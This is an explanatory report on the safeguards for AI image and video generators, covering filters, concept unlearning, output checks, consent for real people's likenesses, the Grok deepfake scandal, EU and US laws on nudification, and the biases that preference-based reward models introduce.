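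Filtering the training data misses new images that the classifiers fail to recognize. A generator can also combine things it learned separately, so removing known abuse images doesn't guarantee that it can't make new ones. A strict nudity filter will also remove medical images and pictures of paintings and sculptures, so the generator may learn less about human anatomy.

### Checking the prompt

The next layer checks the user's text and any uploaded pictures before generation starts. OpenAI first uses a language model to check whether the request violates its policies. A second model, trained to reason about images and intent, then checks everything that goes into the image generator.

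Prompt checks can miss indirect requests, and they can't detect when a harmless prompt will lead to a sexualized picture. They also block legitimate requests. A simple word list might reject "nude lipstick" or a poster about breast cancer screening. A language model can consider the context, but short prompts often leave out what the picture is for.

### Removing the concept

Concept removal, also called unlearning, changes the generator so that it no longer produces a certain kind of picture. Many methods retrain only the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into vectors. They use pairs of an unsafe prompt p_u and a harmless version p_s, and train the new encoder T_θ to satisfy

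T_θ(p_u) ≈ T_0(p_s)

where T_0 is the original encoder. The rest of the generator then receives roughly the same vectors for the unsafe prompt as for the harmless one.

This removes the connection between words and pictures but leaves the model able to draw the pictures. If training covers only some words for nudity, other words may still produce it. Removal also tends to be narrow. When Lei and colleagues tested SDXL on prompts covering several kinds of harm, automatic classifiers judged 58.0% of the original model's pictures inappropriate. After two well-known removal methods, ESD and UCE, the figures were 57.5% and 58.8%.

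Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that retraining the text encoder can also worsen results on harmless prompts. One method, DES, lowered the score on TIFA, a test made up of specific questions about objects, counts, colors and relations, from 76.3 to 71.6. This is a relative drop of 6.2%, and for prompts about food the drop was 13%. The usual measures showed almost no side effects, with FID improving from 17.23 to 16.23 and the CLIP score falling only from 26.5 to 25.5.

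Food has nothing to do with nudity, so the damage must come from a broader change in the encoder. Yousaf and colleagues measured how widely the vectors of harmless prompts are spread:

S = average of ‖z_i − z̄‖²

Here z_i is the vector of one prompt and z̄ is the mean over all prompts. DES reduced the spread to 80% of its original value, and to 68% for food prompts. Another method, Adv-Unlearn, reduced it to 72% and lowered the TIFA score to 63.1. When vectors move closer together, the generator distinguishes less reliably between prompts such as "two golden retrievers" and "three golden retrievers".

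To test this explanation, the researchers added two terms to DES, one that penalizes any loss of spread and another that preserves the similarities between neighboring prompts. The TIFA score recovered to 75.4, while attempts to generate unsafe images succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the original model. Safety and prompt-following evidently conflict less than results from earlier methods suggested.

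### Safe winners and unsafe losers

Preference training can act on the pictures instead of the words. In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.4. To create a preference pair, they generated a picture of a naked person, added noise to it, and denoised it with guidance away from "naked" and toward "dressed". As in Chen and colleagues' repainted pairs, the two pictures share the same general scene, so the pair isolates what the generator should change.

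The loss adds one term to Diffusion-DPO, with the dressed version as the winner:

L = L_DPO + λ · ‖ε_θ(x_T) − ε_ref(x_T)‖²

The extra term keeps the model's prediction on pure noise close to the reference model's. DPO's built-in constraint to stay near the reference model was not enough on its own. With a small β and no extra term, the model produced unrecognizable images for harmless prompts.

Park and colleagues tested the method, DUO, against automated attacks, including some with full access to the weights. It prevented nudity in nearly 90% of cases, a clear improvement on methods that depend on words. The detector looked for only four kinds of exposed body part, so a sexualized picture of a clothed person would count as a success for DUO.

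Harmless pictures seemed to get only slightly worse. In the version with stronger removal, FID rose from 13.52 to 13.59, and the CLIP score fell from 30.95 to 30.84. But these measures did not show the damage from DES. The researchers also warn that DUO may affect harmless things that look similar to the removed concept, which for nudity could include swimwear or classical sculpture.

Online reinforcement learning can also make generators safer. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) trained a generator on prompts focused on nudity, and sexual content fell faster than any other kind of harm. Hate, violence and illegal activity also declined, although training did not target them. The score on GenEval, a test of prompt-following, rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, so safety training doesn't have to weaken that ability. However, GenEval doesn't test whether the generator still handles requests for medical or artistic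 nudity.

### Correcting a picture as it forms

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, leave the generator's weights unchanged and intervene during denoising. Every few steps, a small network estimates from the predicted finished picture how unsafe the result will be. A second network then chooses a strength a between 0 and 1 for the correction:

ε_safe = ε_guided − κ · a · d

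The constant κ limits the size of the correction. To calculate d, the method compares how the user's prompt and a fixed unsafe text each change the unprompted prediction. Where both change it in the same direction, d is the smaller change, and elsewhere d is zero. For example, if the prompt adds 0.3 at some position and the unsafe text adds 0.2, d is 0.2. If the prompt adds −0.3 instead, d is zero and the method does not correct the prediction at that position.

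Reinforcement learning trains the second network to lower the unsafe score while intervening as little as possible. The reward also increases with the finished picture's safety, match to the prompt, and LAION aesthetic score. Rewarding the aesthetic score is questionable because optimizing it made pictures of women less safe in the 2026 audit, though the safety term should counteract this.

The method can remove nudity that the generator produces from a harmless prompt, which a prompt check would miss. But it learns what is unsafe from a nudity detector and OpenAI's moderation model, so it reproduces their mistakes. If those tools wrongly flag a medical drawing, the method may alter it.

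### Checking the finished picture

The last layer examines the output before the user sees it. For video, OpenAI's Sora app checked several frames and a transcript of the audio. For images, OpenAI reports how its whole system handled prompts written to produce sexual violations, with results given as percentages of prompts.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
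| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 10.4 | 87.6 | 2.07 |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 14.5 | 84.5 | 1.04 |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |

Sunburst had the fewest failures, but the test is probably too small to prove an improvement. The percentages fit four, two and one failures in 193 prompts, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in this column. With one failure in 193, the true rate could be nearly 3%. That rate would apply only to deliberately difficult prompts, not to ordinary use.

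The system relies heavily on blocking to handle sexual content. For violence, by contrast, Sunburst produced a safe picture for 83.1% of the prompts, and the system blocked only 16.3%. Perhaps the sexual prompts were harder to interpret harmlessly.

The card doesn't report how often the system blocks harmless requests, and even an accurate classifier can block many. If 1 request in 1,000 violates the rules, and a classifier catches 99% of violations but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, about ten of every eleven blocked requests will be harmless. A stricter threshold would catch more violations but also block more harmless artistic and medical requests.

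Classifiers for new CSAM are especially hard to evaluate because possessing the test material is illegal. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five such commercial products and calls for published accuracy figures, including separate figures for photographs and AI-generated images. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a model card for the company's CSAM image classifier.

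Several layers protect better than one only if they fail on different cases. Three layers that each miss 10% of violations let through only 0.1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same cases. OpenAI uses the same safety model to check inputs and outputs, so the two checks probably make some of the same mistakes. But the output check runs on the generated image, so it can catch nudity that nothing in the prompt suggested.

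### Limits that differ between users

A single rule for adult content will be too strict for some people and too permissive for others. Lei and colleagues therefore trained a generator to adjust to the user. They simulated 1,000 people with different ages, genders, religions and health conditions, and had GPT-4.1-mini guess which kinds of content each would accept. For sensitive topics, including sexuality and violence, they generated an unsafe picture and a safe alternative.

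The label then depends on the user. If the prompt asks for something the user accepts, the unsafe picture is labeled as preferred. Otherwise, the safe one is. For a harmless prompt, the safe picture is preferred for every user, so even a permissive profile shouldn't lead to unrequested nudity. A small added network receives a vector describing the user and learns from these pairs with the Diffusion-DPO loss.

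The table shows results for SDXL. SafetyDPO applies one rule to everyone. The percentage of inappropriate pictures covers several kinds of harm.

| Version | Inappropriate pictures | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.0% | 0.284 | 5.90 | 36.0 |
| SafetyDPO | 46.5% | 0.261 | 5.37 | 36.1 |
| Most permissive profile | 39.0% | 0.302 | 6.05 | 36.4 |
| Middle profile | 29.1% | 0.301 | 5.81 | 35.9 |
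| Strictest profile | 9.6% | 0.287 | 5.51 | 34.3 |

Stricter profiles clearly reduced unsafe content, but the pictures looked somewhat worse and matched the prompt somewhat less closely. Even the permissive profile produced far fewer inappropriate pictures than the original model, so the method may still block content that the user accepts. In a separate test, 35.2% of pictures were unsafe for harmful concepts absent from training, compared with 12.4% for concepts included in it.

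Overall, 68.4% of the pictures respected the simulated user's limits, compared with 57.2% for the best alternative, which combined SafetyDPO with rewritten prompts. GPT-4.1-mini judged the pictures and had also guessed the users' preferences. Lei and colleagues checked its judgments against those of human experts, but that doesn't show that real people with these profiles would want the same limits.

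The main objection is that the system stereotypes people. It may infer that an older religious woman doesn't want to see nudity, although she could be an art historian. In an experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 51.2% of pictures stayed within the user's limits with a list of allowed and banned categories, compared with 38.4% with a personal profile. Using both raised this to 64.3%, which suggests that the profile helped, although the model used to judge the pictures had also generated the users' preferences.

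Lei and colleagues recommend letting users choose their own settings instead of inferring them from personal characteristics. They also want a fixed minimum standard that no setting can change, with CSAM as their example. Personal settings make sense for deciding what an adult is willing to see, but not for deciding what is acceptable to the people in a picture or to others who might see it later.

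## Images and videos of real people

A generated picture of a real person affects that person as well as the user, and the person is usually absent when the picture is made. Whether it harms them depends on who they are, whether they agreed to it, and what someone later does with the file, none of which a rater sees when comparing two images.

### One photo, two users

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a woman in a winter coat and asks the generator to show her in a red bikini. It makes two pictures. In picture A the bikini looks natural, and in picture B the fabric blends into her skin. A reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.3, so it predicts people will choose A 77% of the time.

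That prediction is useful if the woman uploaded the photo herself to shop for swimwear. If a colleague uploaded it to humiliate her, the scores are the same, because the reward model receives the same prompt and pictures. In that case, A is the more harmful picture because it looks real.

More preference data would not help. Let z stand for the facts outside the picture: identity, consent and use. The most that a scorer can learn from picture x and prompt c is an average over them:

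P(harmful | x, c) = Σ_z P(z | x, c) · P(harmful | x, z)

If 95 of 100 such requests come from people editing photos of themselves and 5 come from people editing photos of others without permission, the service estimates the same 5% chance of abuse for every request. It can accept all 100, including the 5 abusive ones, or refuse all 100.

A consent rule asks for the missing facts:

1. Does the picture show an identifiable real person? If not, only the general rules on content apply.
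2. Does this kind of picture need the person's agreement? A realistic swimwear edit does, but a newspaper cartoon of a minister does not.
3. Has this person agreed to this kind of picture, and is the agreement still valid? If not, the service refuses.

The shopper gets her picture once she shows that the face is hers. The service refuses the colleague, and a designer who uploads an invented face passes at the first step. But the service now has to establish who is in a photo and what they agreed to, which is often harder than judging the photo itself. It also cannot foresee how a picture will be used later. A former partner might post the shopper's picture to embarrass her, even though she consented when she made it.

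### Whose likeness, and for what

Generators mostly can't depict private people from their names alone, so abuse usually starts from a photo. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how Grok users made sexualized images from ordinary pictures people had posted online. Requiring consent for realistic edits of private people restricts relatively little public debate, though it can hinder journalism and the editing of family photos.

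A name in the prompt may be enough to generate a public figure's likeness, because the training data contains many captioned pictures of public figures. People have good reasons to depict them without permission, such as satire, criticism and teaching. A cartoon of a senator in handcuffs can make a political point without deceiving anyone, unlike the fake arrest photo in the first section. News organizations may need to reproduce a fake to debunk it.

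The dead cannot consent, and their families may disagree with historians about what is respectful. Minors cannot validly consent to sexual images, so the absolute ban described in the previous section applies whatever they or their parents say. An adult's consent to one sexual image doesn't extend to another, so someone who posed nude for a photographer has not agreed to appear in a generated sex video.

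Videos can also include a cloned voice, which can make a person seem to have said something even if their face never appears. A safety check on a transcript of the audio will detect threats or sexual language, but it cannot identify whose voice is speaking.

### What each control misses

A name filter compares the prompt with a list of protected people. It misses misspellings, descriptions such as "the chemistry teacher from Breaking Bad", and photos uploaded without a name. It can also block prompts for a history lesson or about a private person who shares a celebrity's name. A developer could instead try to remove famous faces from the generator, but training for quality works against this. Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, for instance, treated the loss of celebrities' faces as a fault to fix.

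Face matching turns the face in an uploaded photo into a vector and compares it with those of protected people. If each comparison wrongly reports a match with probability f, a list of N people gives an innocent photo a false match with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N

If each comparison has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match, checking a photo of someone not on the list against all 10,000 people on it has about a 9.5% chance of at least one false match. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more real ones. The list also can't cover private people unless the company builds an enormous database of faces, which is itself a privacy problem. Comparing the photo only with a live selfie of the user avoids the database, but it also rejects photos of anyone else, such as the user's late grandmother.

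Under an opt-in system, nobody's likeness is available until they enroll. This comes closest to the consent rule, at least if the service can verify enrollments and recognize people who haven't enrolled. Its main drawback is that it limits satire, since few politicians will agree to be mocked.

A service can also refuse certain edits, such as removing clothes, on any photo of a person, without needing to identify the person. This fails if the user describes the same edit in words the filter doesn't recognize, or uses another app that runs the same model without the filter. Refusing these edits also blocks virtual fitting rooms and simulations of surgery.

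Output checks catch some of these reworded requests. But a nudity detector can't determine whether the person shown consented, so blocking all nudity also blocks images of adults who agreed to appear nude. The detector also misses humiliating images in which everyone is clothed.

The last safeguard is provenance marks, which record where a file came from. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* describes three kinds for the Sora video app: a visible watermark, signed metadata in the industry format C2PA, and internal search tools that trace a clip back to Sora. Cropping can remove a watermark, a screenshot normally drops the metadata, and the search tools find only OpenAI's own videos, so a video without a mark may still be fake. Marks also don't show whether the person in a video consented, and a fake nude humiliates that person even when it is clearly labeled.

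Watermarks block little speech directly, but they can remove users' anonymity. According to SecurityBrief UK, many Sora videos carried a moving watermark with the creator's name, which could be dangerous for someone mocking an authoritarian government.

### Sora 2 and the historical figures

OpenAI launched Sora 2 in the fall of 2025 with an opt-in likeness system, first called cameos and later characters. A character covered a person's appearance and voice. Its owner decided who could use it and could withdraw access at any time, and OpenAI took measures to block depictions of public figures who had not enrolled. At launch, OpenAI also restricted all video uploads and any uploads of images of photorealistic people.

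OpenAI later loosened the limit on images. SecurityBrief UK reported that users could animate photos of family and friends if they attested that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI now relied on the user's word as evidence of consent, but it moderated these videos more strictly than characters, set even tighter limits for children, and always watermarked the videos when users shared them.

OpenAI's safeguards didn't protect living celebrities well enough at first. The legal analysis *Forgiveness Before Permission* describes how the company strengthened its policies after criticism from the actor Bryan Cranston and others, but still allowed videos of dead celebrities. Users then flooded the app with videos of historical figures doing things they had never done.

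In the best-known case, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in October 2025 after his estate objected to disrespectful videos. It also let representatives of recently deceased public figures ask it to block those figures' likenesses. The system was therefore opt-out for the dead, and a family had to learn of the problem and complain. The pause on King also ruled out respectful depictions, such as a classroom video about his speeches.

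### Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now called SpaceX Super Intelligence), is built into the social network X. According to a lawsuit by Virginia, described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), the company gave all users tools to generate and edit images in December 2025. Anyone could have Grok alter a photo of a real person with a few words. Techdirt recounts that Musk drew attention to the trend by having Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and calling the result "perfect".

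People used Grok to make images of women and children undressed or in sexualized poses. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at at least 23,000, based on research by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate.

Governments reacted within weeks. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X and could fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

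The company first limited image generation and editing to paying users. Later in January, X announced changes meant to stop Grok from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothes. Virginia alleges that the paywall simply made the abuse profitable, and that users could still create such images through Grok's separate app and website. If so, the control failed because it covered only one way to reach the model.

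In June, WIRED still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American elected official on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some may predate the new limits, so the finding is stronger evidence that the site failed to remove deepfakes than that Grok was still generating them. But people were also publicly sharing instructions for getting around the limits.

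The company mainly blames its users. It told the Associated Press that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends accounts and notifies the police. It has also sued a user. Police have arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after reports from X.

Virginia and Oregon both sued on November 23, 2026, and blame Grok's design. Virginia alleges that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and not to treat words like "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily referring to a minor. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports separate private suits in which people allege that Grok made naked images from photos of them as children. All of these claims remain unproven.

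### The EU ban on nudification

EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to ban AI systems that create sexual deepfakes, following the outrage over Grok, as Brussels Signal reported in *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban is part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, and has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers systems that create or alter realistic images, video or audio depicting an identifiable person's exposed intimate parts or that person engaged in explicit sex, unless the person has explicitly consented to that specific creation or edit. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

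A company that puts a system on the market breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain the material without significant technical changes. The explanatory part of the regulation includes data cleaning, refusal training and filters on prompts and outputs among its examples of safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Lawmakers set no maximum failure rate, so regulators will have to decide how unlikely is sufficient.

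The definitions exclude cartoons, physically impossible bodies and nudes of unidentifiable people from the ban. They also exclude virtual fitting rooms and medical simulations, as long as intimate parts stay covered or the person has consented. Brightening an existing nude photo is allowed too.

But the ban also excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. It would therefore usually not cover an unwanted bikini picture, the kind of edit that made Grok notorious, although other laws may apply. The ban on using such systems applies only to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude purely personal use. A teenager who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photo is therefore mainly a matter for national criminal law, while the app's provider falls under the ban.

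National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the rules, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). It has published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until January 8, 2027.

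That same morning, Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. They seemed to rely on checkboxes and pop-up warnings to establish consent.

To avoid harming anyone, the test used a photorealistic picture of an invented person. None of the ten sites rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This doesn't prove a violation, since an invented person can't give or refuse consent. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process photos or set up legal tests with real pictures donated for the purpose. At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labeled as Qwen, an open-weight model from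 Alibaba. The original developer has little control over copies of such a model.

Other EU rules deal with labels and with pictures already online. Since August 2, 2026, deepfakes have needed a label and AI-generated content has needed a machine-readable mark, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Generators on the market before that date had until December 2 to add the mark, according to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026).

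Removal is slower because EU law sets no fixed deadline for platforms. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The 46 are about one in six of the Parliament's women, but the figure includes members found only on pages that link their biography to a nudification tool. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, or about 3% of the women.

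### Publication and removal in the United States

American federal law targets publication rather than the tools used to make images. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones, which it calls "digital forgeries". For adults, the law applies only if the person did not voluntarily expose what is shown in public or commercially, it is not a matter of public concern, and the publication is intended to cause harm or does cause it. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump Signs "Take It Down Act" Into Law* (2025), reads the criminal provisions as aimed at users who post images, not at platforms.

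The law also gave platforms one year from its signing in May 2025 to set up a way for people to report such images, and platforms must now remove an image within 48 hours of receiving a valid notice. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs people to a dedicated complaint website if a platform misses the deadline. The United Kingdom also has a 48-hour rule, according to Shultz and colleagues.

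Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* asks for a signature, the location of the content, contact details and a short good-faith statement that there was no consent. Such a simple notice spares victims a long procedure, but it also makes false or mistaken notices easy to send. Platforms have a reason to remove disputed images even when they are lawful, because keeping them risks a penalty and removing them usually does the platform little harm. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that nonconsensual intimate images do serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship".

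Removal also starts only after the image has been published and reported, so it doesn't help a person whose fake nude circulates in a private chat she doesn't know about.

Minnesota has gone further with a law against nudification technology itself, which xAI sued to block as unconstitutional in July 2026. Mike Masnick of Techdirt condemns both the apps and Grok's part in the trend, but argues that the law is far too broad and that xAI is probably right about the First Amendment.

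## Which faces, groups and tastes preference scores favour

The prompt "a doctor talking to a patient" leaves open the doctor's sex, race, age and looks, so the generator has to fill them in. Preference training can change how it does so, even though nobody asks the raters which kind of doctor they want. The reward model learns the raters' mild preferences, and optimization can then amplify them until nearly every output follows them, just as it can turn a 60% majority for illustrations into output that is 98% illustrations.

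### Raters and attractive faces

For *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people each rank 20 sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". All participants then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

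To keep image quality out of the comparison, the researchers looked only at the two real photographs in each set. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, both when ranking by quality (p = 0.0018) and by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger when they ranked by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). Real photographs can differ in quality too, though none of these carried the dataset's label for blur. The order of the questions is a bigger problem, because people who had just ranked a face first may have rated it more attractive to be consistent.

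The researchers used the same rankings to simulate a leaderboard. From each set, they took a more attractive generated face and a less attractive real one, with average ratings of 67.9 and 34.1. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the generated faces led by about 124 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were the more attractive ones (63.5 against 53.7), they led by only 12 points.

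The 124 points do not measure the error in any existing leaderboard, because the researchers chose pairs with a large difference in attractiveness and every pair showed faces. Many prompts on a real leaderboard involve no people.

### From raters to reward models

To test reward models, Mannering and colleagues used an editing model to strengthen or weaken one of 40 facial attributes at a time in 100 celebrity photographs. Each reward model then scored the 16,000 resulting images, paired with the caption "a photo of a face". The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with edits to "attractive", an attribute that the dataset's annotators had labeled. MPS is another model trained on human preferences.

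| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby (−0.58) |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young (0.56) |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face (0.47) |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose (0.49) |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

Attractiveness was the attribute that correlated most strongly with four of the five preference scores. It was not among the top five attributes for CLIP, the network PickScore and HPSv2.1 started from, so preference training probably introduced the pattern.

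Editing a face to make it more attractive may also change its apparent age or the sharpness of the picture. Real photographs avoid this problem, and in two collections of them, HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness labels. The labels explain about 12% of the variation in the scores, which is a lot for a quality not described in the caption.

ImageReward's weaker bias may come from its instructions. Pick-a-Pic users were told to click the image they personally preferred, and the HPD datasets mixed personal aesthetic appeal with image quality and fit to the text. ImageReward's raters judged fit to the text, fidelity and harmlessness. But ImageReward also differs from the other models in its annotation process and backbone. The experiment with 47 people isolated the effect of the wording, which was modest. The simulated gap was 117 Elo points with the quality instruction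 and 131 with the aesthetic one.

### How optimization changes the people in a picture

Faces also change when a generator is optimized for these scores. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, which adjusts only the starting noise, to raise the HPSv2.1 score of pictures generated from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The generator PixArt-α followed the prompt at first, and a program that predicts attractiveness gave its pictures an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 updates, the average was 0.87. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 even though the pictures now contradicted the prompt. In another run with 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and three from female to male.

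Abdel Magid and colleagues, whose April 2026 audit found that ReNO sexualizes women more than men, also measured whether it changes people's apparent race. They searched for starting noise that made a generator draw, for example, a Black woman for the neutral prompt "photo of a doctor". They did this for 15 occupations, four racial groups and two genders, then optimized the noise for each reward. After optimization for HPS or ImageReward, a classifier labeled more than 80% of the pictures of Black subjects as White. Across all non-White groups, the share labeled as White was 89.2% for HPS, 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. The classifier almost always still labeled White subjects as White.

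The large difference between HPS and CLIP suggests that the reward causes much of this drift. So does a test in which the researchers minimized the reward instead of maximizing it, because non-White subjects then kept their appearance much more often. Part of the drift may still be unrelated to the reward. If a generator draws mostly White doctors by default, noise that yields a Black doctor is unusual, and almost any update could lead back to the default. ReNO also includes a term that keeps the noise typical, which could have the same effect.

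The scores also differ by group. On sets of pictures that vary mainly in race and gender, HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest, even for negative prompts such as "dishonest". Scores for occupations mostly followed US employment statistics, with pictures of men scoring higher for mostly male jobs and pictures of women for mostly female ones. The exceptions all favoured men, who also scored higher for a substantial number of mostly female jobs.

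The direction of the gender drift is less consistent. On the occupation prompts, ImageReward turned more than 39% of female subjects male, whereas HPSv2.1 made portraits more female.

### Aligned video models

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces bias from preference data through reward models to a video generator. Its prompts describe 42 activities, such as a person baking cookies, and some also name one of seven ethnic groups.

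In HPDv2, people preferred pictures of men for 18 of the 26 activities with enough data. In Pick-a-Pic, they preferred pictures of women for 11 of 18. With so few activities, neither count is far from an even split. The reward models differed more clearly. When the prompt didn't specify gender, HPSv2.0 scored pictures of men 0.60 standard deviations higher than pictures of women, while PickScore and HPSv2.1 scored pictures of women about 0.1 standard deviations higher.

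The researchers then fine-tuned one video generator with each reward. The table converts their scores into percentages. The share of men comes from prompts that named an ethnic group but no gender, and the other columns come from prompts that said only "person".

| Video generator | Men | White people | Ethnic groups that appeared, of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 90% | 89% | 4 |
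| With HPSv2.0 | 96% | 87% | 2 |
| With HPSv2.1 | 61% | 93% | 2 |
| With PickScore | 69% | 88% | 5 |

Preference alignment can reduce or increase a gender imbalance, depending on the reward model. Alignment with HPSv2.1 and PickScore reduced the share of men by 29 and 21 points respectively, even though both models favoured women only slightly. Their preference for attractive faces might have contributed, since both made faces more female in the portrait experiments.

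Cai and colleagues say that HPSv2.1 improved the ethnic balance for White people, but their table implies the opposite. They define a group's score as its share minus 1/7, yet some published scores are well below −1/7, which that formula cannot produce. The shares add up to 100% only if the number subtracted is instead 1 divided by the number of groups that appeared. On that reading, which the table above uses, HPSv2.1 raised the White share to 93%. The groups that disappeared entirely accounted for few clips. Black people, for example, made up only about 1% of the output before alignment.

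Alignment also made people's appearance more consistent within a clip. After alignment with HPSv2.0, apparent gender stayed the same across all sampled frames in 98.3% of videos, up from 88.5%. Cai and colleagues describe this as more persistent bias, though a change in a person's apparent gender between frames is a defect in any video.

### What a classifier can measure

An invented person has no racial or gender identity, so a classifier can only estimate how the person would be perceived. Abdel Magid and colleagues averaged CLIP's vectors for portraits of real people who had stated their own race and gender, then assigned each generated picture to the closest of eight groups. They also tried measuring skin tone, but the estimates changed with the lighting. Cai and colleagues combined three vision-language models and compared their labels with people's labels on 400 videos. The models matched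 the human majority for 99.0% of gender labels but only 83.3% of ethnicity labels, so the study's gender results are more reliable. Neither method can label a person as nonbinary or of mixed race.

Classification errors need not create a false trend. Let p be the true share of people who would be perceived as White, s the rate at which the classifier labels them White, and f the rate at which it wrongly labels others White. Then

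observed share = f + (s − f)·p

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.15, a true rise from 20% to 60% looks like a rise from 31% to 63%. Constant error rates make the change look smaller.

But optimization may change the error rates. Suppose it brightens the lighting and smooths skin, raising f to 0.40. The observed share then rises from 31% to 51%, although nobody's perceived race has changed. The audit is somewhat exposed to this problem because it classifies people with CLIP, and HPS is a fine-tuned CLIP that may respond to the same features. Human labelers could check for this by labeling a sample of pictures from before and after optimization.

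### The taste of the LAION predictor

Reward models also favour certain kinds of art. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited the LAION aesthetic predictor, which scores images without using the prompt and helped select training images for the first versions of Stable Diffusion. Among 1.2 billion web images, those with captions mentioning women passed a score of 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality, more often than expected, while those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people passed it less often.

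Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the departments of Islamic, Egyptian or African art. They conclude that the predictor favors Western and Japanese art, but the type of object may matter more than its origin. Greek and Roman art, which much Western art draws on, had the lowest median score of any department, and many images from the low-scoring departments show objects rather than flat pictures.

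The preference for realism is clearer because it also appears among paintings. In a second collection, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic Paris street scenes, scored at least 6.5. Only one of 762 works by Picasso and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did.

The training data helps explain this taste. About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography contest site, whose members rated them. The rest were rated by 294 AI enthusiasts and 18 volunteers, and LAION's founder used his own judgment to decide how to combine the three sources. The contest ratings measured how well a photograph suited a theme such as "skyscapes", so they were not meant as absolute scores. Unconventional photographs tended to divide the voters, but training used only the average rating.

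### Pictures that are meant to look rough

HPSv3 receives the prompt, so it could in principle reward a blurry picture when the user asks for one. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position* with 300 ordinary captions. A vision-language model rewrote each caption to ask for qualities that people usually avoid, such as bad lighting or a gloomy mood. Generators made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewrite, and the reward models had to pick the better match for the rewrite. CLIP was right 91.3% of the time, PickScore 85.1%, ImageReward 76.2%, HPSv2.1 56.5% and HPSv3 38.1%. CLIP's accuracy shows that the prompts were not too hard to understand.

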